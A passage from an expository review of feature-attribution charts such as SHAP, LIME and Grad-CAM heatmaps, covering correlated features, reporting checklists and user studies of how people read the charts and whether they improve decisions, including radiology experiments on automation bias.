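Correlated features make it easier to misread the bars as evidence about causes. If x₁ causes an outcome and x₂ is only correlated with x₁, a model that uses only x₂ can predict equally well, and x₁'s bar will have length zero. Conditional SHAP would divide the credit between the two features, but that isn't evidence about causes either. To tell which feature is the cause, researchers need an experiment that changes one without the other, or outside knowledge of how the features are related.

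### Groups, ranges and a reporting checklist

When correlated features share credit unpredictably, their combined score can be much more stable than their individual scores. In the example with two identical columns, the SHAP scores add up to 1 for all four models and in both versions, so a chart with one bar for the pair would avoid the problem.

With other models, it matters whether the user groups features before or after computing the scores. In the example where the output required both A and B, adding C, a copy of B, left B and C with a combined score of 0.333, although B alone had scored 0.375. Treating B and C as a single feature before computing the scores restores the 0.375. High correlation alone doesn't justify merging features. The Lending Club pairs had stable rankings, so merging them would have hidden real differences. An auditor also can't tell from a single bar for "postcode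 and income" which of the two a lender's model relies on.

Retraining the model several times shows which rankings are stable. Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five models and, if some pairs look unstable, averaging the scores over at least 25. For two features whose true average scores differ by Δ, and whose score difference varies between models with standard deviation σ, the number of models needed to keep flips below 5% is about

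M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

For the two measures of cell size in the breast cancer data, Δ/σ was about 0.15, so M is about 120. Averaging 25 models reduced their flip rate only from 45% to 30%. The paper also reports a flip rate of 0% for averages of 50 models, but this means little because there were only 50 models, so every such average was the same.

Importance scores averaged over retrained models describe the training procedure and can be wrong about the one model in use. If half the models use only x₁ and half use only x₂, the average gives each feature 0.5, a score that neither has in any single model. A chart could show both the current model's score and how much scores vary with retraining by marking the current score on a line from the lowest to the highest score across retrained models, which for x₁ would run from 0 to 1.

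Bar charts would be less confusing if researchers reported how they computed the scores. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attribution scores. They group the assumptions behind the scores into five choices: how the method represents an absent feature, what it compares the input with, which path it follows between the two, how it generates altered inputs, and what quantity it passes back through the network. Not every choice applies to every method. For example, the path matters for Integrated Gradients, and the altered inputs matter for LIME.

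These five choices determine the scores for one model and one prediction. A global chart also depends on the statistic that summarises the scores and on the training run that produced the model, so its caption should state those too. For the two identical columns, the caption might read: "Average absolute interventional SHAP scores, with all rows in the dataset as the baseline. The columns contain the same information, and their order changed in 12 of 25 retrained models."

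## Experiments on whether people read the charts correctly

People can misread even a chart with a complete caption. To find out how often they do, researchers show people charts that explain a model and ask them questions. Most people can find the longest bar. But many also draw conclusions that the scores don't support, and they do only somewhat better than guessing when they try to predict the model's next output.

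### Bar, waterfall and force plots

In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of drawing the same SHAP scores. Suppose a model's average prediction for a house is $200,000, and for one house the number of rooms adds $60,000 and the local crime rate subtracts $20,000. A bar chart shows these as two bars pointing in opposite directions. A waterfall plot puts the bars end to end, from $200,000 up to $260,000 and back down to $240,000, so readers can follow the sum to the prediction. A force plot puts the bars in a single strip, with those that raise the price on one side of the prediction and those that lower it on the other.

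In the first experiment, 267 people with at least a bachelor's degree looked at charts for a 12-feature model of Boston house prices. Each person saw two of the three designs, for two different houses, and answered the same nine questions about each. Two questions were about which features mattered most or least, four were about the direction of a feature's effect, and three were about the combined effect of several features.

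The paper reports its results as log-odds, where a value z corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For the bar chart, z is 1.94 for questions about which features matter, 1.94 − 2.18 = −0.24 for direction and 1.94 − 1.98 = −0.04 for combined effects. The table gives the approximate percentages of correct answers for an average participant, converted from the log-odds for each design.

| Design | Which features matter | Direction | Combined effect |
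|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

The force plot was clearly worse for finding the important features. The waterfall plot did slightly better than the bar chart, but the difference could be due to chance, even though the waterfall plot is mainly meant to help readers add up the bars. When people saw the waterfall plot second, it did slightly better than the bar chart on direction and combined effects, so a little practice may help.

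The 44% for direction understates how well people read the bars. Some of these questions had several correct options. Another asked for something that SHAP scores can't show, and at most 9% of people answered it correctly. The figure for the other three questions is roughly 56%. One of the questions about combined effects was also hard for a reason unrelated to the charts. It asked for the smallest set of features that would bring the price above a certain level, and 52% of people would have been right if any set that did so had counted.

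Collaris and colleagues suspected that some of the errors might come from odd design choices in the SHAP software, such as a waterfall plot that runs from bottom to top and a force plot that puts the features that raise the price on the left. They reversed both choices and repeated the experiment with 279 new people, but found no notable improvement. They tentatively recommend the plain bar chart.

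Across all 546 people, those who reported more knowledge of AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly worse. The effect was small and people rated their own knowledge, so this result is weak evidence about professional data scientists. But it suggests that some familiarity with AI is not enough to prevent misreadings.

### Conclusions that the scores do not support

Almost everyone got one question wrong, which asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. The correct answer was "You cannot tell", but 91% of people said that the price would rise or fall. As the earlier example of x² − x showed, increasing a feature with a negative bar can raise the output. Collaris and colleagues suggest that people relied on common sense, such as that more crime makes houses cheaper. People may also have taken the direction of the bar as the answer, and the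 experiment can't separate these explanations.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of over-reading on 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The researchers used two simple models, logistic regression and a decision tree, whose importance scores they could check exactly, so any mistakes came from the readers and not from a faulty chart.

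One of the charts ranked seven health measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), by their importance to a model that predicted disease risk. Participants judged two statements about it, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer" for each. They could judge one statement from the chart, for example that glucose was the most important factor, and 68% of people got it right. The other was about direction, for example that a higher BMI and more insulin would increase the predicted risk. The bars didn't show whether a measurement raised or lowered the risk, so the right answer was "cannot infer". The paper's regression results imply that only about 20% of people chose it, less than the third expected from random guessing.

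People who wrongly read a direction into the chart were also more confident than those who saw that it gave none. But for the statement that could be judged from the chart, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly.

Xuan and colleagues found a similar pattern with a map of how the model's prediction changes as two features vary. This was the easiest explanation to read, and 85% of people correctly understood what it showed, but many assumed that the two features on the map were the most important ones. Fewer people (53%) understood a sentence describing a change that would alter the prediction, but more (39%) recognised what it left out. The researchers conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also easy to over-interpret. That may be true, but each format was tested with different statements, and some may have been more tempting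 than others.

Participants chose "cannot infer" for an average of about 1.9 of their eight statements, although it was correct for four. Test-taking habits may explain some of the errors, since people expect a quiz question to have an answer. But patients and loan applicants also expect a chart to answer their question.

Background knowledge is harder to rule out. Most people have heard that a high BMI is linked to diabetes, so they can judge the statement about BMI without looking at the chart. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, noticed the same problem in a trial run with house prices. People interpreted names such as "crime rate" instead of the scores, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5 for the main experiment. Renaming reduces the influence of background knowledge but makes the test less realistic,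 because people who use these charts at work can see the names.

### Coloured words

In a text heatmap, a long word gets a larger patch of colour than a short one with the same score. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this affects readers. Participants saw sentences with each word on a red background, paler or darker depending on its score, and rated how important a particular word was to the model from 1 to 7.

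In the first run of the experiment, 50 people rated words in 150 English reviews. In the second, 25 people rated words in German sentences that a model was supposedly fact-checking. In the third, 60 people rated words in English reviews coloured by Integrated Gradients. The scores that set the colours in the first two runs were random, so a word's colour had no connection with its length or meaning.

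The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people broadly read the heatmap as intended. But word length also affected the ratings in all three experiments. In the English reviews with random scores, longer words seemed more important up to about eight letters, after which the effect declined. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning also seemed more important there than equally coloured neutral words. In both experiments with random scores, words in longer sentences seemed less important. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter. They were judging what ought to matter to the model rather than what the heatmap showed.

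People also compared each word with its neighbours. One explained that they had rated a word 3 because it had the third darkest of four shades. Schuff and colleagues count this as a distortion, because every sentence used the same colour scale. The comparison would be sensible with much real software, which rescales each heatmap separately, so that shades can be meaningfully compared only within a heatmap.

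The 60 people in the third experiment also saw the scores as bars of equal width, one for each word. The bars removed the effect of word length but not most of the other effects. Schuff and colleagues also adjusted the colours to cancel out the misjudgements they expected. This stopped ratings from drifting during the experiment, but word length then distorted them in a different way. A given shade of red has no single correct rating from 1 to 7, so these results show what shifts people's judgements but not how many readings were wrong.

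### Predicting what a network will do

Another way to test understanding is to ask people to predict a model's output on new inputs. This is harder than reading a chart, because people have to work out from a few examples how the model behaves in general.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict what an image network would detect in 14 photographs. For half of the photographs, participants had to say whether it would detect a cat, and for the other half, a horse. As a guide, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, but nobody saw a heatmap for the photograph they had to judge.

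People who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.045) but amounts to less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. The heatmaps didn't make people more confident.

Across both groups, participants predicted 79.4% of the network's correct detections but fewer than half of its mistakes, even though heatmaps are supposed to help people anticipate errors. They expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right for only six of the 14 photographs (42.9%). The researchers had deliberately included many mistakes, so the same optimism might have produced more accurate predictions with an ordinary selection of photographs.

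Someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%, beating both groups, because the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, including four where it was wrong. The network had also reported the animal in nine out of every 12 examples, which was a hint that "yes" would usually be the right answer.

The heatmaps did change what people noticed. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network responded to, and sorted the answers into parts that a heatmap could highlight, such as legs or ears, and general properties, such as lighting or background. Parts made up 83.9% of the answers from people with heatmaps and 54.6% from those without. The answers from people with heatmaps weren't necessarily more accurate, because the network may also have been sensitive to contrast or brightness, which a heatmap can't show in one place, and the heatmaps may have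 drawn attention away from these properties.

Jalali and colleagues tested how well people could read charts and predict a network's output. Their 46 participants, who had experience with machine learning or data science, saw either LIME or SHAP charts for a network that sorted apartments into three price classes. SHAP charts were significantly harder to interpret for apartments near the boundary between two classes. People's predictions improved when they also saw charts for apartments that the network had misclassified and for counterfactual examples. Alqaraawi and colleagues had already included an image network's mistakes among their examples, so seeing mistakes is evidently not enough to make such a network predictable. The apartment network had only five features, which gave people much less to learn.

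### Confidence before and after a test

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for it in people who used SHAP scores to learn about a loan model.

Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with the model's estimate of its default risk. Red cells marked values that raised the estimate, blue cells marked values that lowered it, and stronger colours meant larger SHAP scores. They could load more requests or make one up to see what the model would predict. They then wrote down how they thought the model worked, answered eight prediction questions and saw their results. After each step they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing which features mattered more than others and 7 meant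 also knowing how they interacted.

Forty people took part in video calls with a researcher, and 107 took part online on their own. The online group first saw the estimates without any colours. The table shows their average ratings.

| Stage | Video calls | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the estimates without colours | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the coloured table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
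| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The colours made the online group feel that they understood the model better, but after seeing their results they rated their understanding lower than before seeing any colours. Writing an explanation was enough to make the people on video calls less confident, but it had little effect on the online group, who spent less time on it and on the other tasks.

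People on video calls got an average of only 2.85 of the eight questions right and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. Everyone who took the test had seen the colours, so the experiment doesn't show whether the colours helped or hurt people's predictions. Almost anyone might also lower their rating of their own understanding after doing badly on a hard test. The experiment shows that people at first overestimated their understanding, but not that SHAP scores are worse in this respect than other explanations.

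Six of the people on video calls thought aloud as they worked. Some noticed a cell with an unusually strong colour, realised that the features must interact, and entered made-up requests to see what would change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test. Others had assumed that increasing a feature's value must always push the risk in the same direction. When they found exceptions, they called the model illogical instead of revising their assumption.

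### Why a better chart can lower trust

People who understand an unfair model have good reason to trust it less, although designers often hope that explanations will increase trust. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* with 818 people, most of them non-experts. The model recommended whether to approve loans based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and it favoured men. In one pair of cases, a man and a woman were identical in every other feature, but only one got the loan.

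In the main comparison, 438 people each saw one of six designs: the SHAP waterfall plot, the SHAP force plot, the LIME bar chart, a coloured table of scores (ELI5), "if–then" rules (Anchors), or ceteris paribus profiles, which plot the model's output as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. Where possible, the researchers used the same SHAP scores and feature order in every design, so that the results would depend on the design and not the method of calculation.

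People answered questions about the model's decision, the most influential feature and the features that pushed towards "yes" or "no". They also rated how fair the model was and how much they trusted it. The table lists the average scores, starting with the design that made the model seem most biased. The three columns use different scales.

| Design | Perceived bias | Trust | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
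| SHAP force plot | 15.0 | 45.8 | 38.7 |
| LIME bar chart | 14.2 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| ELI5 table | 13.9 | 51.4 | 36.3 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 12.6 | 52.0 | 39.7 |
| Anchors rules | 11.9 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Ceteris paribus profiles | 10.5 | 58.3 | 23.9 |

Trust rises at every step as perceived bias falls. Comprehension follows this order less closely, but people who understood the model better tended to trust it less (r = −0.28). The analysis suggests that they trusted it less because they noticed the bias. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust, which together imply a fall in trust of about 0.63 per point of comprehension. When the analysis controlled for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect on trust.

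These are only correlations, so Kaufman and colleagues ran three more experiments, reusing one group from the main comparison and adding 380 people. They report the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations.

- Some people saw ceteris paribus profiles that also displayed each feature's contribution as a number when they moved the mouse over it. They understood the model better than those without the numbers (d = 0.68), saw more bias (0.22) and trusted it less (−0.26).
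- Others saw the same kind of chart for either the biased model or a fairer one. The fairer model seemed less biased (−0.33) and earned more trust (0.44).
- In the last experiment the model stayed biased, but one chart was more complex than the other and made the bias less noticeable. People who saw the complex chart perceived less bias (−0.27) and trusted the model more (0.20), although they understood it almost equally well.

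The lower trust in the first of these experiments and the higher trust in the second were both appropriate. On test data, the biased model had approved loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women, so people who learned this from a chart were right to be wary. A rise in trust is a poor sign that a chart works, because in the last experiment Kaufman and colleagues raised trust just by redesigning the chart to make the bias harder to notice.

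Trust also depended on things unrelated to reading the chart. People trusted the model far more when they thought it would give them a loan, or agreed that it should refuse them one (d = 1.26). Some thought even the fairer model discriminated, just because sex and age were among its inputs. Lower trust therefore doesn't prove that someone has understood a chart. Feeling well informed doesn't prove it either, since people's ratings of their own understanding had a correlation of only 0.33 with their comprehension scores.

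### What counts as understanding

The share of correct answers depends heavily on the task, and some tasks are easier to guess than others.

| Task | Correct answers | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out important house features from a bar chart | 87% | 25% |
| Judge a statement that an importance chart settles | 68% | 33% |
| Recognise that the chart doesn't settle a statement | about 20% | 33% |
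| Predict an image network's detections after seeing heatmaps | 61% | 50% |
| Predict a loan model's output after seeing coloured scores | 33% to 36% | 23% |

The tasks can also differ in whether they reward caution. Xuan and colleagues counted it as a mistake to conclude more than the chart showed, but people had to generalise to new cases to do well in the experiments of Alqaraawi, Chromik, Jalali and their colleagues. A cautious reader who answered "I can't tell" would do well on the first test and badly on the others. A low prediction score therefore doesn't mean that people misread the charts, since they may have read every colour correctly but lacked the information to predict the next output.

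Collaris and colleagues included a quiz question with a questionable expected answer. They asked which features would increase the predicted price if the model didn't consider them, and expected participants to choose those with negative bars. But removing a feature doesn't generally change the output by the length of its bar, as the two-sign diagnosis network showed. Someone who knew this might have hesitated and lost marks. This could be one reason knowledge of AI didn't help, although the experiment can't confirm it.

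### Errors from the drawing and errors from the score

If redrawing the same scores in another way removes an error, the original drawing caused it. For example, word length no longer affected people's ratings once bars replaced the colours. The force plot probably causes errors too, since people found the important features more easily when a bar chart showed the same scores. But in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, people understood force plots almost as well as waterfall plots. That model had only five features instead of 12, so the strip was less crowded. Some of Kaufman's participants also found it confusing that SHAP uses red for positive contributions and blue for negative ones.

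Other errors come from what the score measures. A SHAP score doesn't measure how a home's predicted price would change if the crime rate rose, so a homeowner can't learn this from a bar chart, waterfall plot or force plot of the scores. A clearer design may even make readers more likely to draw the wrong conclusion. Similarly, a global chart of average absolute scores can't show whether a feature raises or lowers predictions, because absolute values have no sign.

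Questions like the homeowner's need a different calculation, such as a ceteris paribus profile, which plots the predicted price against the crime rate with everything else fixed. People who used these profiles scored poorly in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, but most of the quiz questions were about how strongly each feature had influenced the decision, which the profiles are not designed to show. They would probably have done better on a question about what would happen if an applicant worked ten more hours a week.

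Readers' own beliefs cause other errors, such as discounting a red full stop or assuming that crime must lower the price. A better drawing may not correct these errors, and a more accurate score won't either. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits and adding other explanations to fill the gaps. For a global bar chart, a note could read: "A longer bar means the model relies more on that measurement. It does not show whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk." Their experiment didn't test whether such a note would help.

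## Experiments on whether the charts improve decisions

Researchers have tested directly whether charts improve decisions, because someone can read a chart correctly and decide no better than before. A chart can also help someone who misreads part of it, for example by prompting a doctor to look at an X-ray again. Most experiments with doctors found small benefits or none. However, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026) that radiologists followed wrong AI advice about half as often when they also saw heatmaps.

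### Advice with a chart against advice alone

If doctors become more accurate when a program shows them its diagnosis and a heatmap, the diagnosis alone might explain the improvement. To isolate the effect of the heatmap, researchers need to compare doctors' accuracy when they see both with their accuracy when they see only the diagnosis.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* describes a weaker comparison. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images without heatmaps and then with Grad-CAM heatmaps, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. The heatmaps may have helped, but the radiologists were seeing the same images for the second time, and a bright spot on a lump is also a clue to the network's answer.

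Researchers also need to score right and wrong advice separately, because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. A chart that makes all advice more convincing helps when the advice is right and does harm when it is wrong. If the model is right with probability p, a person's overall accuracy is

accuracy = p × R + (1 − p) × W

where R is the person's accuracy when the advice is right and W is their accuracy when it is wrong. Suppose that R is 85% and W is 40% without a chart, and that a convincing chart changes them to 90% and 25%. If the model is right 80% of the time, overall accuracy rises from 76% to 77%, although people now catch far fewer of the model's mistakes. If the model is right only 60% of the time, the same chart lowers overall accuracy from 67% to 64%.

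Automation bias can be strong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

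### A placebo for bar charts

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested whether a chart can influence people even if its bars mean nothing, using a bar chart of random numbers as a placebo. Participants had to choose the better of two models, rather than decide whether to follow advice about a particular case.

The researchers recruited 796 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person made ten choices between two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings in New York. One model was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, so the New York model was more accurate. People saw an importance bar chart and an error figure for each model, and were told not to choose by the error alone.

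Some people saw SHAP scores, some saw importances from a linear model (either ridge or lasso regression), and some saw the random numbers. All the charts had the same design. The researchers also used two versions of the data, one with 19 numeric features and a sparser one with eight more features. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Source of the bars | 19 features | Sparser data | Both |
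|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso regression | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

People shown random bars chose correctly 60.2% of the time on the sparser data, although their charts contained no information. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these people picked the model with the lower displayed error. That strategy gave the right answer in six of the ten cases with the sparser data and in five of the ten with the other version of the data.

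On the sparser data, people with SHAP charts did 19.5 points better than a coin flip, but only 9.3 points better than people with meaningless placebo charts. With 19 features, the lead over the placebo was 3.1 points. People with ridge regression charts did 13.5 points worse than the placebo on the sparser data, so a chart with real information can lead to worse choices than a meaningless one.

Dinu and colleagues conclude that the charts were only marginally useful for this task, which slightly understates the result for SHAP. If the eight groups were about the same size, each percentage comes from roughly 1,000 choices, and chance would typically make two of them differ by about 2 points. The 3.1-point lead could therefore be noise, but the 9.3-point lead is harder to attribute to chance. The larger lead may still not hold for other listings, because the experiment used only ten cases and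 some were much easier than others. The number of bars, which ranged from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect.

A meaningless chart can seem useful partly because people invent a meaning for it. When Schuff and colleagues highlighted random words in reviews, participants made up explanations of why those words were predictive, according to *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024).

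### Chest X-rays with right and wrong advice

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, saw their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They got advice from a standard AI model for some patients and from a systematically biased one for others. Some clinicians also saw picture-based explanations of the advice. The article does not specify how the researchers made these pictures, so it is unclear whether they were heatmaps from a real network.

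Without advice, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Standard advice raised their accuracy to 75.9%, or 77.4% with explanations. Biased advice lowered it to 61.7%, or 63.9% with explanations. The explanations therefore recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost to biased advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Two thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be biased by patients' demographics, so many had no particular reason to look for signs of bias.

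Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) used boxes instead of heatmaps in an experiment with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists (summarised in RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, 2024). Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant, which was right for six and wrong for two. In half of the experimental conditions, the advice came with a box around the supposed abnormality. In the other half, it came with a typical X-ray of the suggested disease. Three radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation by hand and drew tighter boxes when the assistant was supposed to be more confident.

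When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw typical X-rays. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. The second difference could easily be due to chance, especially since each physician saw only two wrong suggestions. Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", meaning relying on the advice without checking it.

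If all errors are equally serious, the gain of 7.5 points and the loss of 2.5 points suggest that boxes are the better choice whenever the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. But the results don't show whether boxes are better than advice alone, because everyone in the experiment saw some kind of explanation, and the typical X-rays may have made people less accurate. The boxes were also more precise than most real heatmaps, which often match radiologists' outlines poorly.

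*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) used heatmaps from a real network and did include a condition with advice alone. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students, most of whom had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right for 70% of the X-rays. It came alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM heatmap for 20, with a written explanation generated by the model for 20, and with both for 20. The order of the four conditions was random.

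Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the conditions. When the advice was wrong, however, people did 6.2 points worse with text alone than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points worse than with both. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw only text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. These results favour heatmaps over text, but they don't establish that a heatmap is better than no explanation.

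Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, though these ratings don't measure faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues compared the higher-rated half of the explanations with the lower-rated half. A good explanation of right advice encourages people to accept it, and a poor explanation of wrong advice gives them a reason to reject it. A poor explanation of right advice or a good explanation of wrong advice has the opposite effect, and in these cases people with heatmaps were 4.9 points less accurate than people with no explanation.

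In the two favourable situations, participants did 4.5 points better with a heatmap and text than with a heatmap alone. They also did better than with no explanation, although the paper gives the gain as 4.3 points in one place and 6.3 in another. Their preferences matched these effects poorly. On average, they ranked text alone highest and heatmaps alone lowest, below no explanation. They also thought the model with heatmaps was less accurate than the model with text, although the researchers had given both the same accuracy. Heatmaps increased the average time per X-ray from 36.0 to 39.6 seconds.

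### Gains and null results in other medical tasks

In an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, average accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with AI advice alone and 88.5% with both advice and heatmaps. The advice accounted for 5.2 of the 6 points gained. These averages don't show whether the heatmaps affected accuracy differently when the advice was right than when it was wrong.

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* examined 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists. In the first part, groups received different amounts of information explaining the AI's suggestions, including a heatmap, and their errors did not differ significantly. In the second part, everyone received all the information, but some first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both. The videos made no significant difference either. However, all the radiologists saw the same 15 mammograms,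 so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit that occurs only with certain kinds of error.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports a more favourable result. Radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, one group with only the AI's advice and the other with heatmaps as well. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to X-rays with and without lesions, was 79.1% without heatmaps and 83.8% with them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 1.1 to 8.3 percentage points, so the true benefit could be small or substantial.

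Both groups had a detection rate of 90.4%. If this means that the radiologists identified 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, they must have judged 67.8% of the healthy X-rays correctly without heatmaps (2 × 79.1 − 90.4) and 77.2% with them. The benefit would then have come entirely from fewer false alarms.

Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, describes a larger trial in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in head CT scans. Each person reviewed 50 scans under three conditions: no AI, AI advice alone, and AI advice with annotations drawn over the scan. The advice was right 80% of the time. When it was right and came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. This figure combines the effects of the advice and the annotations, so it doesn't show how much the annotations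 added. Yesil also doesn't report how the odds changed when the advice was wrong.

The trial also found that people lost more accuracy by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice. When the AI is 80% accurate, right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so people have many more chances to wrongly reject advice than to wrongly accept it. A chart that makes people trust the AI more could therefore be useful overall if the AI is accurate enough.

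### Mammograms with altered advice

Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three sessions between March and June 2024. The radiologists worked without AI in the first session, with AI recommendations in the second, and with both recommendations and Grad-CAM heatmaps in the third. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the recommendations were categories similar to those of BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. For 30% of the mammograms, the researchers secretly moved the recommendation by one category.

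Half of the altered recommendations appeared before the radiologist had given an opinion. Radiologists followed 65 of 180 of them (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with heatmaps. The other half appeared after the radiologist's first opinion, and radiologists changed a correct opinion towards the wrong recommendation 61 times (33.9%) without heatmaps and 31 times (17.2%) with them.

These effects are much larger than those in the experiments with X-rays. After adjustment for other factors, the estimated effect of the recommendations that came first was smaller, with an odds ratio of 0.56. Applied to the original rate of 36.1%, this implies a fall to about 24% instead of 17.8%, which would still be a considerable improvement.

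What the result means depends on how the researchers altered the advice. AuntMinnieEurope describes changes to the recommendations but not to the heatmaps. If the heatmaps still came from the network's original output, they could have exposed the false advice. For example, if the network found nothing suspicious and the researchers then raised its recommendation by one category, a heatmap with no clear focus would have given the radiologist a reason to doubt the higher category.

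When a network makes its own mistake, the heatmap and the advice come from the same calculation. The heatmap may then highlight the harmless spot that misled the network, which could make the mistake look reasonable. So if the heatmaps were unaltered, the experiment tested whether they help radiologists notice advice that doesn't match the network's output. It would be weaker evidence of whether heatmaps expose the network's own errors, which are the main concern in a hospital.

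However, even an unaltered heatmap might not have revealed much. Moving a recommendation by one category changes the degree of suspicion, and a network could highlight the same lump whether it classified it as probably harmless or suspicious. The heatmaps may instead have worked by making radiologists look at the lump again. Pesapane recommends using heatmaps to prompt a second look in the essay *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, but warns that a heatmap indicates "where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

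Another problem is that the session with heatmaps always came last. The gap of at least a month between sessions made it harder to remember particular mammograms but didn't remove the effects of practice. By the final session, each radiologist had already seen 60 altered recommendations and may have become more sceptical of the AI. Kayser and colleagues reduced this problem by randomising the order of their conditions.

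Growing scepticism alone might also have made the radiologists reject correct advice. But on the unaltered cases, their accuracy was 90.1% with advice and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% in the first session, without AI. They evidently still got some benefit from the AI, although practice could explain part of the improvement. It would be more useful to compare their accuracy with that in the second session, when they had the advice but no heatmaps.

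The experiment was run at a single centre, and half of the mammograms showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. The altered recommendations were also more frequent than the errors of a typical clinical system. Pesapane and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that heatmaps can reduce automation bias, not as an estimate of how often that bias occurs in hospitals.

### Why the results differ

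The experiments used different pictures, readers and tasks. In their review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) also found the effect of attribution charts on decisions unclear. The table shows what accompanied the advice in four of the experiments and what happened when the advice was wrong or biased.

| Experiment | Picture | Could it contradict the advice? | Effect on wrong or biased advice |
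|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Origin not specified | Unclear | Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 63.9%, possibly by chance |
| Prinster and colleagues | Hand-drawn box | Unlikely, since the box was part of the simulated advice | 23.6% accuracy, against 26.1% with typical X-rays |
| Kayser and colleagues | Grad-CAM heatmap from the network giving the advice | Sometimes, if it highlighted an implausible region | Helpful or harmful, depending on the heatmap |
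| Pesapane and colleagues | Grad-CAM heatmap, with altered advice | Probably, if the heatmap was unaltered | Radiologists followed 17.8% of it instead of 36.1% |

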